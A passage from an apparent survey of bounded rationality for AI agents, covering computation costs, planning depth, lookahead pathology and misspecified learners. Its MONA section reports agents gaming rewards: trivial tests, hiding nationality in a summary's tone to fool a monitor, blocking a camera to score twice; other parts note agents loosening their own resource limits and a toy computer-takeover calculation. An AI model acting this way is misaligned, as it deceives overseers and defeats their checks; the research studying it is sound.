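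In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the agent can simulate it before choosing. Here, each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.005. After one successful simulation, the agent's estimate for the uncertain action rises to 5/9. A shortsighted agent, which values each computation as if it were the last, stops at this point because one more simulation can't push the estimate below one half. The best policy continues until successes and failures differ by two. Its expected net payoff is 0.532, compared with 0.523 for the shortsighted agent. Hay and colleagues prove that the shortsighted rule may stop too early but never continues when the best policy would stop.

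*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) penalizes an agent according to the algorithm it chooses. The penalty can reflect running time, memory or how hard the algorithm is to think of. In one example, an agent gains $1,000 for correctly deciding whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and collects $1 if it passes. If the penalty grows with running time, the agent may do best to use a quick method that is usually right, and pass when the method takes too long.

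Halpern and colleagues use the same idea to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. If each piece of evidence takes some effort to absorb, an optimal agent stops reading once another piece is worth less than the effort, and ignores the rest. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can then receive the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, because one of them stopped early. Each agent was right to stop when it did, given its own estimate of what more evidence was worth, but it will also miss a warning that arrives later.

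In psychology, *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) narrows down the mechanisms that could explain human thought by assuming that people use their limited resources rationally. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that some AI safety proposals have adopted this idea because the people an AI serves have limited cognitive abilities.

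Researchers now apply the value of computation to language models that reason at length before answering. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as reasoning that continues when its expected benefit no longer justifies the resources it uses. Classical theory assumes that, apart from using resources, a computation can't make the agent worse off, since the agent can always ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for language-model agents, so additional computation may worsen their decisions even when resources are unlimited. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes measuring the benefit of further reasoning by giving the same model the same question with randomly assigned reasoning budgets.

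### How a price differs from a hard limit

Icard distinguishes two ways to account for resources when assessing a program. One can subtract a penalty for resource use from its performance, or one can exclude programs that exceed a resource limit and ignore differences in resource use among the rest. Liu credits the economist Roy Radner with a related distinction between models that add such penalties to otherwise standard optimisation and models that depart from it more deeply.

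A penalty on run time and a fixed deadline can favour different programs. In the three-procedure example, quality rises by exactly 0.1 for each second of run time, so the seven-second procedure is best if the penalty per second is less than 0.1, and running nothing is best if it is more. A per-second penalty of any size never makes the five-second procedure strictly best, but a known deadline of six seconds does.

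A price also limits the average amount of computation rather than the maximum. An optimal agent never expects to spend more on thinking than it would gain from knowing everything relevant, and from this Hay and colleagues derive a ceiling:

E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

For example, if perfect information is worth $10 and a computation costs one cent, the agent expects to perform at most 1,000 computations, though a particular run may take many more. In the simulation example, whenever successes and failures are equal in number, the probability that they are equal again two simulations later is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. There is therefore no limit on how many simulations the agent may run, but the chance that it is still undecided, with successes and failures equal, after 20 simulations is only about 0.0003. Some problems do have a maximum. If the uncertain action's success rate is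 equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy at the same price never runs more than 47 simulations.

The limit on expected computations also rises with the stakes. If perfect information is worth $10 million, the same price of one cent per computation allows an expected billion computations. A price therefore restrains an agent least when the agent has the most to gain by its own score, which is a serious weakness if the score is wrong.

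Halpern and colleagues show how a penalty for computation can act as a deadline. In a version of the prime-number problem, a correct answer is worth 10 and a pass is worth 1. The first 2²⁰ steps of computation carry no penalty, but an agent that uses more loses 10. Even a correct answer would then leave it with nothing, so it does better to pass in time. The penalty has this effect only because it is as large as the reward. If a correct answer were worth 1,000, an agent that overran would still keep 990, whereas a machine that switches off after 2²⁰ steps enforces the limit whatever the answer is worth.

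Neither approach guarantees that the bound will survive the agent's own actions, as the persistence premise requires. Halpern and colleagues point out that once a theory of decisions includes computation, the agent can calculate the value of a more powerful computer. The same is true of a better algorithm. An agent that can buy hardware or rewrite its code may therefore have a reason to loosen its own bound, whether that bound is a penalty on computation or a hard limit.

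### What the guarantee depends on

Bounded optimality guarantees quality only relative to a machine, a class of environments and a stated utility, so it doesn't ensure any minimum level of performance. On a machine five times slower, even the two-second procedure would take 10 seconds, so every program in the example would be worth zero and all of them would be bounded optimal.

The guarantee also concerns average performance across environments. Suppose one program earns 0.01 more than its rival in ordinary environments but loses 1,000 in one environment in a million. That rare loss lowers its average by only 0.001, so it still has the higher average. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests a similarly relative standard for correctness, under which an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. This may be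 a fair way to assess an agent, but a dam controller could meet the standard and still flood a town because it had no time to check the gates.

Finding the optimal program may also be intractable. Russell and Subramanian have efficient methods because their machine only runs procedures in sequence. Even for this machine, they report a result by John Binder that an algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case to find the best sequence, if it can learn the deadline's distribution only by querying its value at one time after another. Icard cites further work showing that finding the best strategy under limited resources is often as hard as solving the original task, and that evolution faces the same obstacle. For a more complex agent, designers will usually have to accept whatever good program they can find, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

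A mistake in the utility function is more dangerous. Suppose the three procedures sort mail, and the quality of each is its chance of choosing the right bin. The stated utility is 1 for a correctly sorted letter and 0 otherwise. In reality, a letter in the wrong bin has a utility of −1, while a rejected letter has a utility of 0 because a clerk sorts it by hand. The two-second procedure, which is right 20% of the time, then has a true value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The five-second procedure has a true value of 0, and the seven-second procedure 0.4. With the same uniform deadline, the programs compare as follows.

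| Program | Value by the stated utility | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every letter | 0 | 0 |
| Seven-second procedure alone | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Five-second procedure alone | 0.25 | 0 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | −0.30 |

Running all three procedures in order ties for the best result by the stated utility, but it is worse than rejecting every letter. The seven-second procedure alone is the most useful of these programs, but it isn't bounded optimal.

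A machine five times slower would be safer here, because every letter would go to the clerk and the sorter would do no damage. But this protection depends on a harmless default and on the harmful program being too slow to finish. In the two-button example, almost any machine can compare two scores, so its bounded-optimal program opens the dam. Russell similarly describes the main risk from AI as very competent machines pursuing objectives whose solutions turn out to be unwanted. Bounded optimality makes an agent as competent as its hardware allows, so by itself it does nothing to reduce that risk.

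The definition also conflicts with the completeness premise, which requires the bound to cover all the optimisation behind a decision. The machine's limits apply only while the program runs, but the definition selects from every program the machine could hold. A designer with a much larger computer could work out the best responses in advance and store them in a table. The agent would then find each action in a single step, with almost no search of its own.

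## Limited lookahead and short planning horizons

An agent that reads its actions from a stored table never looks ahead. Most planning agents look a limited number of steps ahead and rely on an estimate for everything after that. A chess program, for example, may search ten moves deep and then estimate how good the resulting positions are.

### Lookahead with an estimate at the end

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, study an agent that has a model of how its actions change the world. It also has an estimate V̂(s) of the total future reward available from each state s. With H-step lookahead, the agent searches for the H actions that maximise

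E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V̂(s_H)]

The average is over the outcomes the model predicts. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and plans again from there.

Search depth, H, is the number of steps the agent simulates before it acts. It is easy to confuse with two other horizons. The effective horizon depends on the discount factor γ, and people often define it as 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. The training horizon is the number of steps of later reward that a learning algorithm credits to an action. For example, a network that has learned from whole games of chess has a training horizon of a full game, but it can play strong chess without explicit search, at a search depth of zero.

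*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) presents a method for looking H steps ahead without checking every sequence of actions. The computation required grows with the number of states the agent can reach in H steps, which may be far smaller than the number of sequences. The paper also proves that an agent that improves its estimates by acting needs less experience if it looks further ahead, with an upper bound that falls roughly in proportion to 1/H.

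### How much value short lookahead can lose

Let J be the expected discounted sum of rewards, this time without the rescaling by 1 − γ. Sikchi and colleagues prove that

J(best) − J(lookahead) ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) × [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v]

The quantity ε_v is the largest error in the value estimate for any state. It enters the plan only after H steps, so the bound discounts it by γ^H. The planning error ε_p is how far the agent's chosen sequence falls short of the best one under its model. The term C is the contribution of errors in the model. The fraction 1/(1 − γ^H) equals 1 + γ^H + γ^(2H) + …, which adds up the losses from successive blocks of H steps. The 2 is there because the agent may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one.

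With a perfect model and exact planning, only the value error remains. For γ = 0.9 and H = 1, the loss is at most

2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) × ε_v = 18 ε_v

For H = 10, γ^H is about 0.349 and the loss is at most about 1.07 ε_v.

| Depth H | Value error multiplied by | Planning error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 1.1 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent with this discount factor can collect at most 10 in total. With a value error of 0.5, a one-step planner could lose as much as 9 of that total, but a ten-step planner could lose only about 0.54. An agent with no value estimate counts all rewards beyond the horizon as zero, so its value error may be as large as 10. The bound for H = 10 is then 10.7, which is more than the agent could collect in total.

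Value errors can be large in practice. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured them in a widely used planning agent for simulated robots. The agent overestimated its future reward by 15% when making a one-legged robot stand and by 2,159% when making a humanoid with 61 controls run. The paper attributes these errors to how the agent gathers data. The planner steers the agent away from many of the states whose value it overestimates, so the agent seldom gets the experience that would correct those estimates.

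A backgammon program has a nearly perfect model of the game, since it has access to the rules and the odds of every dice roll. *PureTD* (2026) reports that a learned program's error rate, as scored by a standard analysis program, was 0.80 without lookahead, 0.40 with one turn of lookahead and 0.29 with two.

Planning further ahead can make an agent less accurate if it runs out of computation before the search finishes. In *Depth or Description?* (2026), an agent had to choose seven queries before classifying a case, with a fixed allowance of computation for each choice. It was right 99.5% of the time when it planned two queries ahead and 61.5% when it planned three ahead. The deeper search did not finish evaluating even one candidate for the first query, so the agent used a default. The gap disappeared when the agent searched at depth one, then two, then three, and kept what it had found.

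Shallow planning may also lose little reward because of the problem's structure. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of a problem's rewards and dynamics that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

### Short horizons as protection against model error

A learned model makes small mistakes, and these accumulate along a planned sequence. In the bound, C measures this:

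C = ε_m × [R_max × Σ tγᵗ + γ^H × H × V_max], summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Here ε_m is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any set of next states. R_max is the largest reward and V_max the largest value estimate. A prediction t steps ahead can be wrong by up to t × ε_m. With γ = 0.9 and V_max = 10 R_max, C grows from 9 ε_m R_max at depth 1 to about 59 ε_m R_max at depth 10.

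The factor 2/(1 − γ^H) in front of C shrinks at the same rate as C grows, so the model error adds 180 ε_m R_max to the bound at every depth. The growth in C alone therefore doesn't show that shallow search is better. But the model error's contribution rises with depth if the value estimates stay below their theoretical maximum. With V_max = 5 R_max, for example, it rises from 90 ε_m R_max at depth 1 to about 126 ε_m R_max at depth 10. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when errors in the value estimate outweigh errors in the model.

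Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give a clearer reason to plan over a shorter horizon. Their agent estimates its model from n observations of each action in each state. It then plans with a discount factor that may be lower than the one used to judge its performance. Let h be the effective horizon it plans with and h_eval the one that counts. Their bound on the loss then becomes

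loss ≤ R_max × [(h_eval − h) + 2h²e]

where e is a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The part h_eval − h is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and 2h²e is the cost of trusting the model. Suppose h_eval = 100 and e = 0.01. Planning over the full 100 steps gives a bound of 200 R_max, which is useless because no agent can lose more than 100 R_max. The best bound is 87.5 R_max, at h = 25. If better data halves e, the best planning horizon doubles to 50.

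Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting. If only immediate reward counts, the best policy is the same whatever the world's dynamics, as long as each state has a single highest-paying action. As the horizon grows, more policies could be optimal under some dynamics. With ten states, two actions and known rewards that are not all equally good, the number rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies an agent chooses among, the more likely one of them is to look good only because of quirks in the data. (The number of candidate policies also enters e, so a longer horizon costs slightly more than the example allows for.)

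The bound is very loose, but the effect appears in experiments with little data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and judged performance with a discount factor of 0.99. Their agents learned from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. The best discount factor for planning was below 0.7 on average, and it rose with the amount of data. Similarly, when the agent knew the rules but could sample only a limited number of possible futures, an intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

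*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to an agent that faces a series of similar tasks. Learning from earlier tasks makes the agent's model of the next one more accurate, so it can usefully plan further ahead.

Recent neural-network models show a similar trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varies only the planning horizon of a trained agent on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the agent's usual horizon of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

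A model's one-step accuracy is an unreliable guide to how far ahead it can plan. On one navigation task, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found that the least accurate of three models was by far the best long-horizon planner. A possible reason is that the more accurate models made the planner commit to extreme actions, but the models also differed in how much recent history they used, so the cause remains uncertain.

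### Lookahead pathology

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found that deeper minimax search could produce worse moves, even when a program knows the rules of the game. Minimax works backwards from scored positions, assuming that each player picks the best available move. In a family of artificial board-splitting games, it chose worse moves the deeper it searched. Researchers call this effect lookahead pathology.

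Searching deeper can make a program choose worse moves. Suppose every position offers two moves. In a winning position exactly one of them keeps the win, and in a losing position both lose. The program scores positions as wins or losses and gets one in ten wrong, at random. If it scores the positions directly after its own two moves, choosing at random when the scores are equal, it picks the winning move 90% of the time. This falls to 83% if it searches three moves deep and 73% if it searches five. The program recognises a losing position only if it scores both continuations correctly, which nearly doubles the chance of a mistake. If both moves in a winning position kept the win, the program would have to misjudge both to miss it, and errors would tend to cancel.

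Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a unified explanation that Nau and colleagues published in 2010. Pathology is most pronounced when three conditions hold:

- each position offers many moves;
- nearby positions have unrelated values;
- the scoring function distinguishes only a few levels.

In most real games, nearby positions tend to have similar values, and deeper minimax search was a key reason for the success of the chess computer Deep Blue. But Nau and colleagues found pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions, in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

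Nguyen and Ramanujan ask whether Monte-Carlo tree search has the same problem. This method grows a search tree one position at a time and averages the scores it finds below each move. In its most popular version, called UCT, the program at each position s follows the move to the position s′ with the highest value of

Q(s′) + c × √(log n(s)/n(s′))

Q is the average score so far, n is the number of visits, and the exploration constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried.

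Their test games have a critical rate, which is the probability that a move other than the designated best one throws away a won position. They prove that at a critical rate of 1, UCT with a budget of N positions shows lookahead pathology if

c ≥ √(N³/(2 log N))

With a large exploration constant, more search brings the program closer to random guessing, even if it scores every position perfectly. The large constant forces the program to explore all moves evenly. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is almost the same below a good move as below a bad one. With two moves per position, the share approaches two thirds at the levels where the program moves and one third at its opponent's levels, whichever move the program made first. As the search deepens, the average scores of good and bad moves therefore become indistinguishable.

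For N = 100, the condition requires an exploration constant c of about 330, whereas a standard choice is √2. But Nguyen and Ramanujan often saw pathology at much lower values in their experiments, which used 500 games for each setting and budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search reduced accuracy at every exploration constant they tried. At a rate of 0.9, pathology was clearest with many moves per position and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

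They also estimated critical rates in four samples of about 20,000 chess positions each, using deep searches by the Stockfish engine to judge which side was winning. In about 40–50% of positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the winner. Later in the game, most positions had a critical rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. Chess therefore contains many positions with critical rates as high as those in the pathological games. This doesn't show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, because the critical rate varies during a chess game but is fixed in the artificial games.

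### Longer reasoning in language models

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of language models' recent progress in reasoning to the extra computation they use before answering.

Longer reasoning doesn't help on every task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to find exceptions, and on some of them accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. A drop counted as a decline only if it exceeded 2% and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Longer reasoning also did little harm on an older set of tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so reasoning length and model size seem to cause different failures.

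A model can reason for longer without planning further ahead. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tests lookahead more directly by asking language-model agents to plan one, two or three actions at a time. Every model tested was correct less often when it had to plan more actions at once. The models included GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 series, which are no longer the strongest available.

Some systems explicitly search ahead through a model's possible next thoughts. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives the best number of steps for such a search and finds that more steps do not always help. On arithmetic puzzles, best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, matched or beat Monte Carlo tree search with similar total compute.

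### Can a short-sighted agent do long-run harm?

Limiting an agent's lookahead does not necessarily limit its effects, because some serious harms don't require a long plan. The two-button agent, for example, looks only one step ahead and still floods a town. A value estimate can also supply the long-run aims that a short search lacks. If the estimate is exact, an agent that looks one step ahead and maximises r + γV̂(s′) is optimal over an unlimited horizon.

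Suppose that taking over a computer gives an agent a reward of −1 now and 0.5 at every later step, with γ = 0.99. A one-step planner without a value estimate counts only the −1 and declines. A one-step planner with an accurate value estimate values the later rewards at 50, so it calculates that the takeover is worth −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5 and goes ahead, although it has simulated only one step.

To make agents safer, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a learned value estimate to a short-horizon planner so that it accounts for distant events. In one simulation, a planner that looked five steps ahead earned more reward than a one-step planner and needed fewer safety interventions. Looking nine steps ahead brought no further gain in the end.

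Short lookahead removes one motive for long-run harm, but it doesn't limit how large that harm can be. An agent with no value estimate has no reason to prepare a plan whose benefits come after its horizon, but it also can't avoid dangers beyond that horizon. If a reservoir will overflow in 20 steps and the operator has to open a valve 15 steps beforehand, an agent that looks 10 steps ahead will notice the danger too late.

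### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A designer can also shorten the training horizon. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. It mainly targets hacks that take several steps, where an early step earns little by itself but sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these early steps because it credits early actions with later rewards.

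MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It trains the agent to maximise only

r(immediate) + r(approval)

The approval reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. This has the same form as one-step lookahead, except that the overseer supplies the estimate of future value. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the current state and rewards, but not later ones. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

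Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

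In the loan application environment, which had a built-in bias, the correct decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and their nationality every time. The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The agent then decided from the summary alone, earning 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Without using nationality, it could earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

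The ordinary agent scored higher than this by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summary. The monitor detected almost nothing wrong, giving penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the change barely affected it.

The remaining environment was a small grid where the agent was meant to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. Training with MONA even removed this behavior from an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time.

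These results depend on where the approval comes from. If the overseer's approval equalled the best long-run value under the flawed reward, MONA would produce an optimal policy for that reward, including any hacks. Farquhar and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the loan environment. When they based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the agent learned to influence those decisions through its tone. They therefore recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be, without observing what it leads to.

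MONA doesn't stop hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. The method also removes only the incentive that training creates for multi-step hacks, so a model may still pursue one for other reasons. An action with a high immediate reward may also happen to set up a later hack.

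A longer horizon doesn't always produce a higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where an agent that optimises one step ahead receives a reward of 91 and one that optimises two steps ahead receives −91. They therefore offer no general guarantee, and their results don't provide the known upper limit on harm that the transmission premise requires.

The method also makes agents less capable. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each state, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But it will usually earn less measured reward than an agent trained over the full horizon, and it will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could have found it. In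 2025 they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. Designers can recover some performance by lengthening the training horizon, but in the grid environment this also made agents more likely to block the camera.

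## Restricted sets of hypotheses

Some agents can consider only certain models or follow only certain rules, whereas a planner with a short horizon may still have an accurate model of the world. For example, a program that fits a straight line to temperature records can't represent the seasons, however much data it receives. Learning theorists call the set of available models or rules a hypothesis class, and their guarantees are relative to the best member of the agent's class.

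### Learning the best rule in a class

Suppose an agent has to choose one rule from a finite class H. It tries every rule on the same n randomly drawn examples and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how misleading the examples can be. For a single rule, the chance that its error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by more than e is at most 2 exp(−2ne²). The chance that this happens to any of the |H| rules is at most |H| times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for e gives

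e = √(ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n))

This error can count twice, once for the chosen rule and once for the best one. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

error(chosen) − error(best in H) ≤ 2e = √(2 ln(2|H|/δ) / n)

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the excess error is at most about 0.046. With a million rules, the bound rises only to 0.059, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

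Theorists call this setting agnostic learning because it assumes nothing about the correct rule, though it does assume that future cases come from the same source as the examples. More importantly, the best rule in the class may be poor. If every available rule sends at least 40% of letters to the wrong bin, an agent can meet the guarantee while missorting almost 45% of them. Error rates also average over all cases, so an agent with a low error rate may still do badly on rare ones. An event that occurs once in a million cases has only a 1% chance of appearing among the 10,000 examples.

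Russell and Subramanian extend this kind of bound from single rules to whole agents. Their machine runs a sequence of decision procedures until a deadline, and now it has to learn those procedures from experience. For each possible run time, it learns a procedure that is within ε of the best one in its class. It also estimates the quality of each learned procedure to within ε_q, then builds the program that looks best according to these estimates. Their Theorem 7 bounds the loss:

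V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

Here l_opt is the best program the machine could build from the best procedures in each class, and l is the program it actually builds. The proof uses the fact that a program's value is a weighted average of the qualities of its procedures. Replacing the best procedures with the learned ones therefore lowers the program's value by at most ε. Choosing by estimates lowers it by up to 2ε_q more, since the estimation error again counts twice.

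The bound holds with probability above 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in the optimal program and δ and δ_q are the chances of failure for each procedure and each estimate. Suppose a mail sorter has to learn three procedures, all used in the best program. It picks each from 1,000 candidates using 10,000 examples and estimates its quality with 10,000 more. Setting δ = δ_q = 1/120 makes the bound hold with probability above 95%, and gives an ε of about 0.050 and an ε_q of about 0.017. The sorter then loses at most about 0.083 in value.

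### When a smaller class does better

A small class may exclude the best rules, but it also gives the agent fewer chances to pick a rule that only looks good on the examples. For example, the best rule in a class of ten might err 15% of the time, and the best rule in a class of a million might err 5% of the time. With δ = 0.05, the guarantees on the chosen rule's total error are as follows.

| Examples | Ten rules | A million rules |
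|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 600 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

These are upper bounds, and the actual errors may be much lower. But the pattern matches Jiang and colleagues' finding that short planning horizons help when data are scarce.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have built a theory of human judgement on this effect. They call a simple rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. For example, suppose one investment fund's true average return is 1 percentage point a year higher than another's, but the difference varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 points. An investor who estimates the average difference from 25 years of records will typically be off by 2 points, while one who assumes that the funds are equally good will be off by 1. Estimating becomes more accurate only with more than 100 years of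 records.

If the funds really differed by 5 points, four years of records would be enough to match the simple assumption. So ignoring the records works well in the first market and badly in the second. A rule is ecologically rational only relative to a particular environment, and it may stop working when that environment changes.

### When the truth lies outside the class

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each model in its class and updates these probabilities as data arrive. If the class includes the true model, that model's probability tends to rise. Otherwise the agent is misspecified, and its beliefs settle on the model in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

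Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, 50% and 90%. Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the truth is 0.020 for the 50% model and 0.311 for the 90% model. The odds in favour of the 50% model typically grow by a factor of e^0.291 with each toss, so after 100 tosses they are over a trillion to one, and the agent is almost certain of a false model.

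KL divergence also gives very little weight to rare events. Suppose an agent can choose between two models of a dam. The first describes everyday behaviour perfectly but puts the chance of a flood at one in a trillion, when it is really one in a million. The second has the right chance of a flood but predicts a daily coin toss at 51% instead of 50%. The KL divergence is about 0.000013 for the first model and 0.0002 for the second, so in the long run the agent settles on the first, which understates the flood risk by a factor of a million.

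The problem becomes harder when the agent acts on its beliefs, because its actions affect the data it sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such an agent can end up. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, every action the agent takes is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only the models that minimise

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × KL(true results of x ‖ results of x under model θ)

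The sum runs over actions, and σ(x) is the probability that the agent takes action x. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so the data can't correct a false belief about it. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has at least one such equilibrium, and that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria.

One of their examples formalises a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A student performs a task, is praised or criticised by an instructor, and performs again. The two scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the instructor's comments have no effect on the second score. The instructor wants that score to be high, but loses reputation by criticising an above-average performance or praising a below-average one. The loss is κ times the distance of the first score from the average.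 The best policy is therefore to be honest, praising above-average performances and criticising the rest.

But the instructor considers only models of the form

second score = first score + effect of the comment + noise

These models leave out regression to the mean, the tendency of more ordinary results to follow extreme ones. Suppose the instructor begins with the honest policy. Criticized students average −0.80 on their first attempt and 0 on their second, so criticism seems to raise performance by 0.80. The average for praised students falls from 0.80 to 0, so praise seems to lower performance by the same amount.

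With κ = 2, an instructor who criticises a student who scored s above average loses 2s in reputation and seems to gain 1.60. The instructor therefore starts to criticise everyone who scores below 0.80. This changes the data, because only the very best students now receive praise, and their scores fall even further on the second attempt. The process settles when the cutoff reaches 0.88. Criticism then seems to add 0.33 and praise to subtract 1.43, which is just enough to justify the cutoff. The instructor now criticises 81% of students instead of 50%, loses about 0.26 more in reputation per student, and gains nothing in return.

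More students would only make the instructor more confident. A slightly larger set of models would solve the problem. If it included models in which the second score depends less strongly on the first, the instructor would learn that neither the first score nor the comment matters.

A false model doesn't always lead to a bad decision. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker pays progressive taxes but believes that the tax rate on extra income is the same at every level. The worker learns the right rate for their own income and works the right amount. A worker who mistakes their average tax rate for the rate on extra income works too much.

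Behaviour may also fail to settle on a single action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller that can charge 2 or 10 and would sell an average of 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher. The seller considers only models in which demand falls less steeply than this. If it always charges 2, it expects to sell 10 units at the higher price and earn 100 instead of 68. But if it always charges 10, it learns that it sells only 2 units, and the lower price looks better again. In equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 cases out of 36 and 10 in the other.

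### Agents that cannot work out every consequence

An agent may also be unable to calculate what its own knowledge implies. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Bayesian decision theory assumes that the agent has already done every relevant calculation, so the only way to follow it is to work out the digit, which is probably infeasible. If no feasible method predicts the digit better than a coin toss, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

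Logical induction, a theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats these probabilities as market prices. Its main requirement is that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from the prices while risking only a limited amount. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner that meets this requirement can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs.

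Oesterheld and colleagues develop a related theory for decisions. Their agent faces a long series of choices, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward. They call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
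- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to test it by following its recommendations. The total of rewards minus promises in these tests must then fall without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new digit of π and a guaranteed payment x. The hypothesis "take x and expect x" is always right, so the agent can't go on rejecting it, and its estimates must rise to at least x. The hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" yields 0.5 on average, so the estimates must also rise to at least 0.49. The same argument works for expected values even closer to 0.5. Since the estimates can't stay above the actual rewards, the agent must earn at least the larger of x and 0.5 on average. It can only do so by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above it, with at most rare exceptions.

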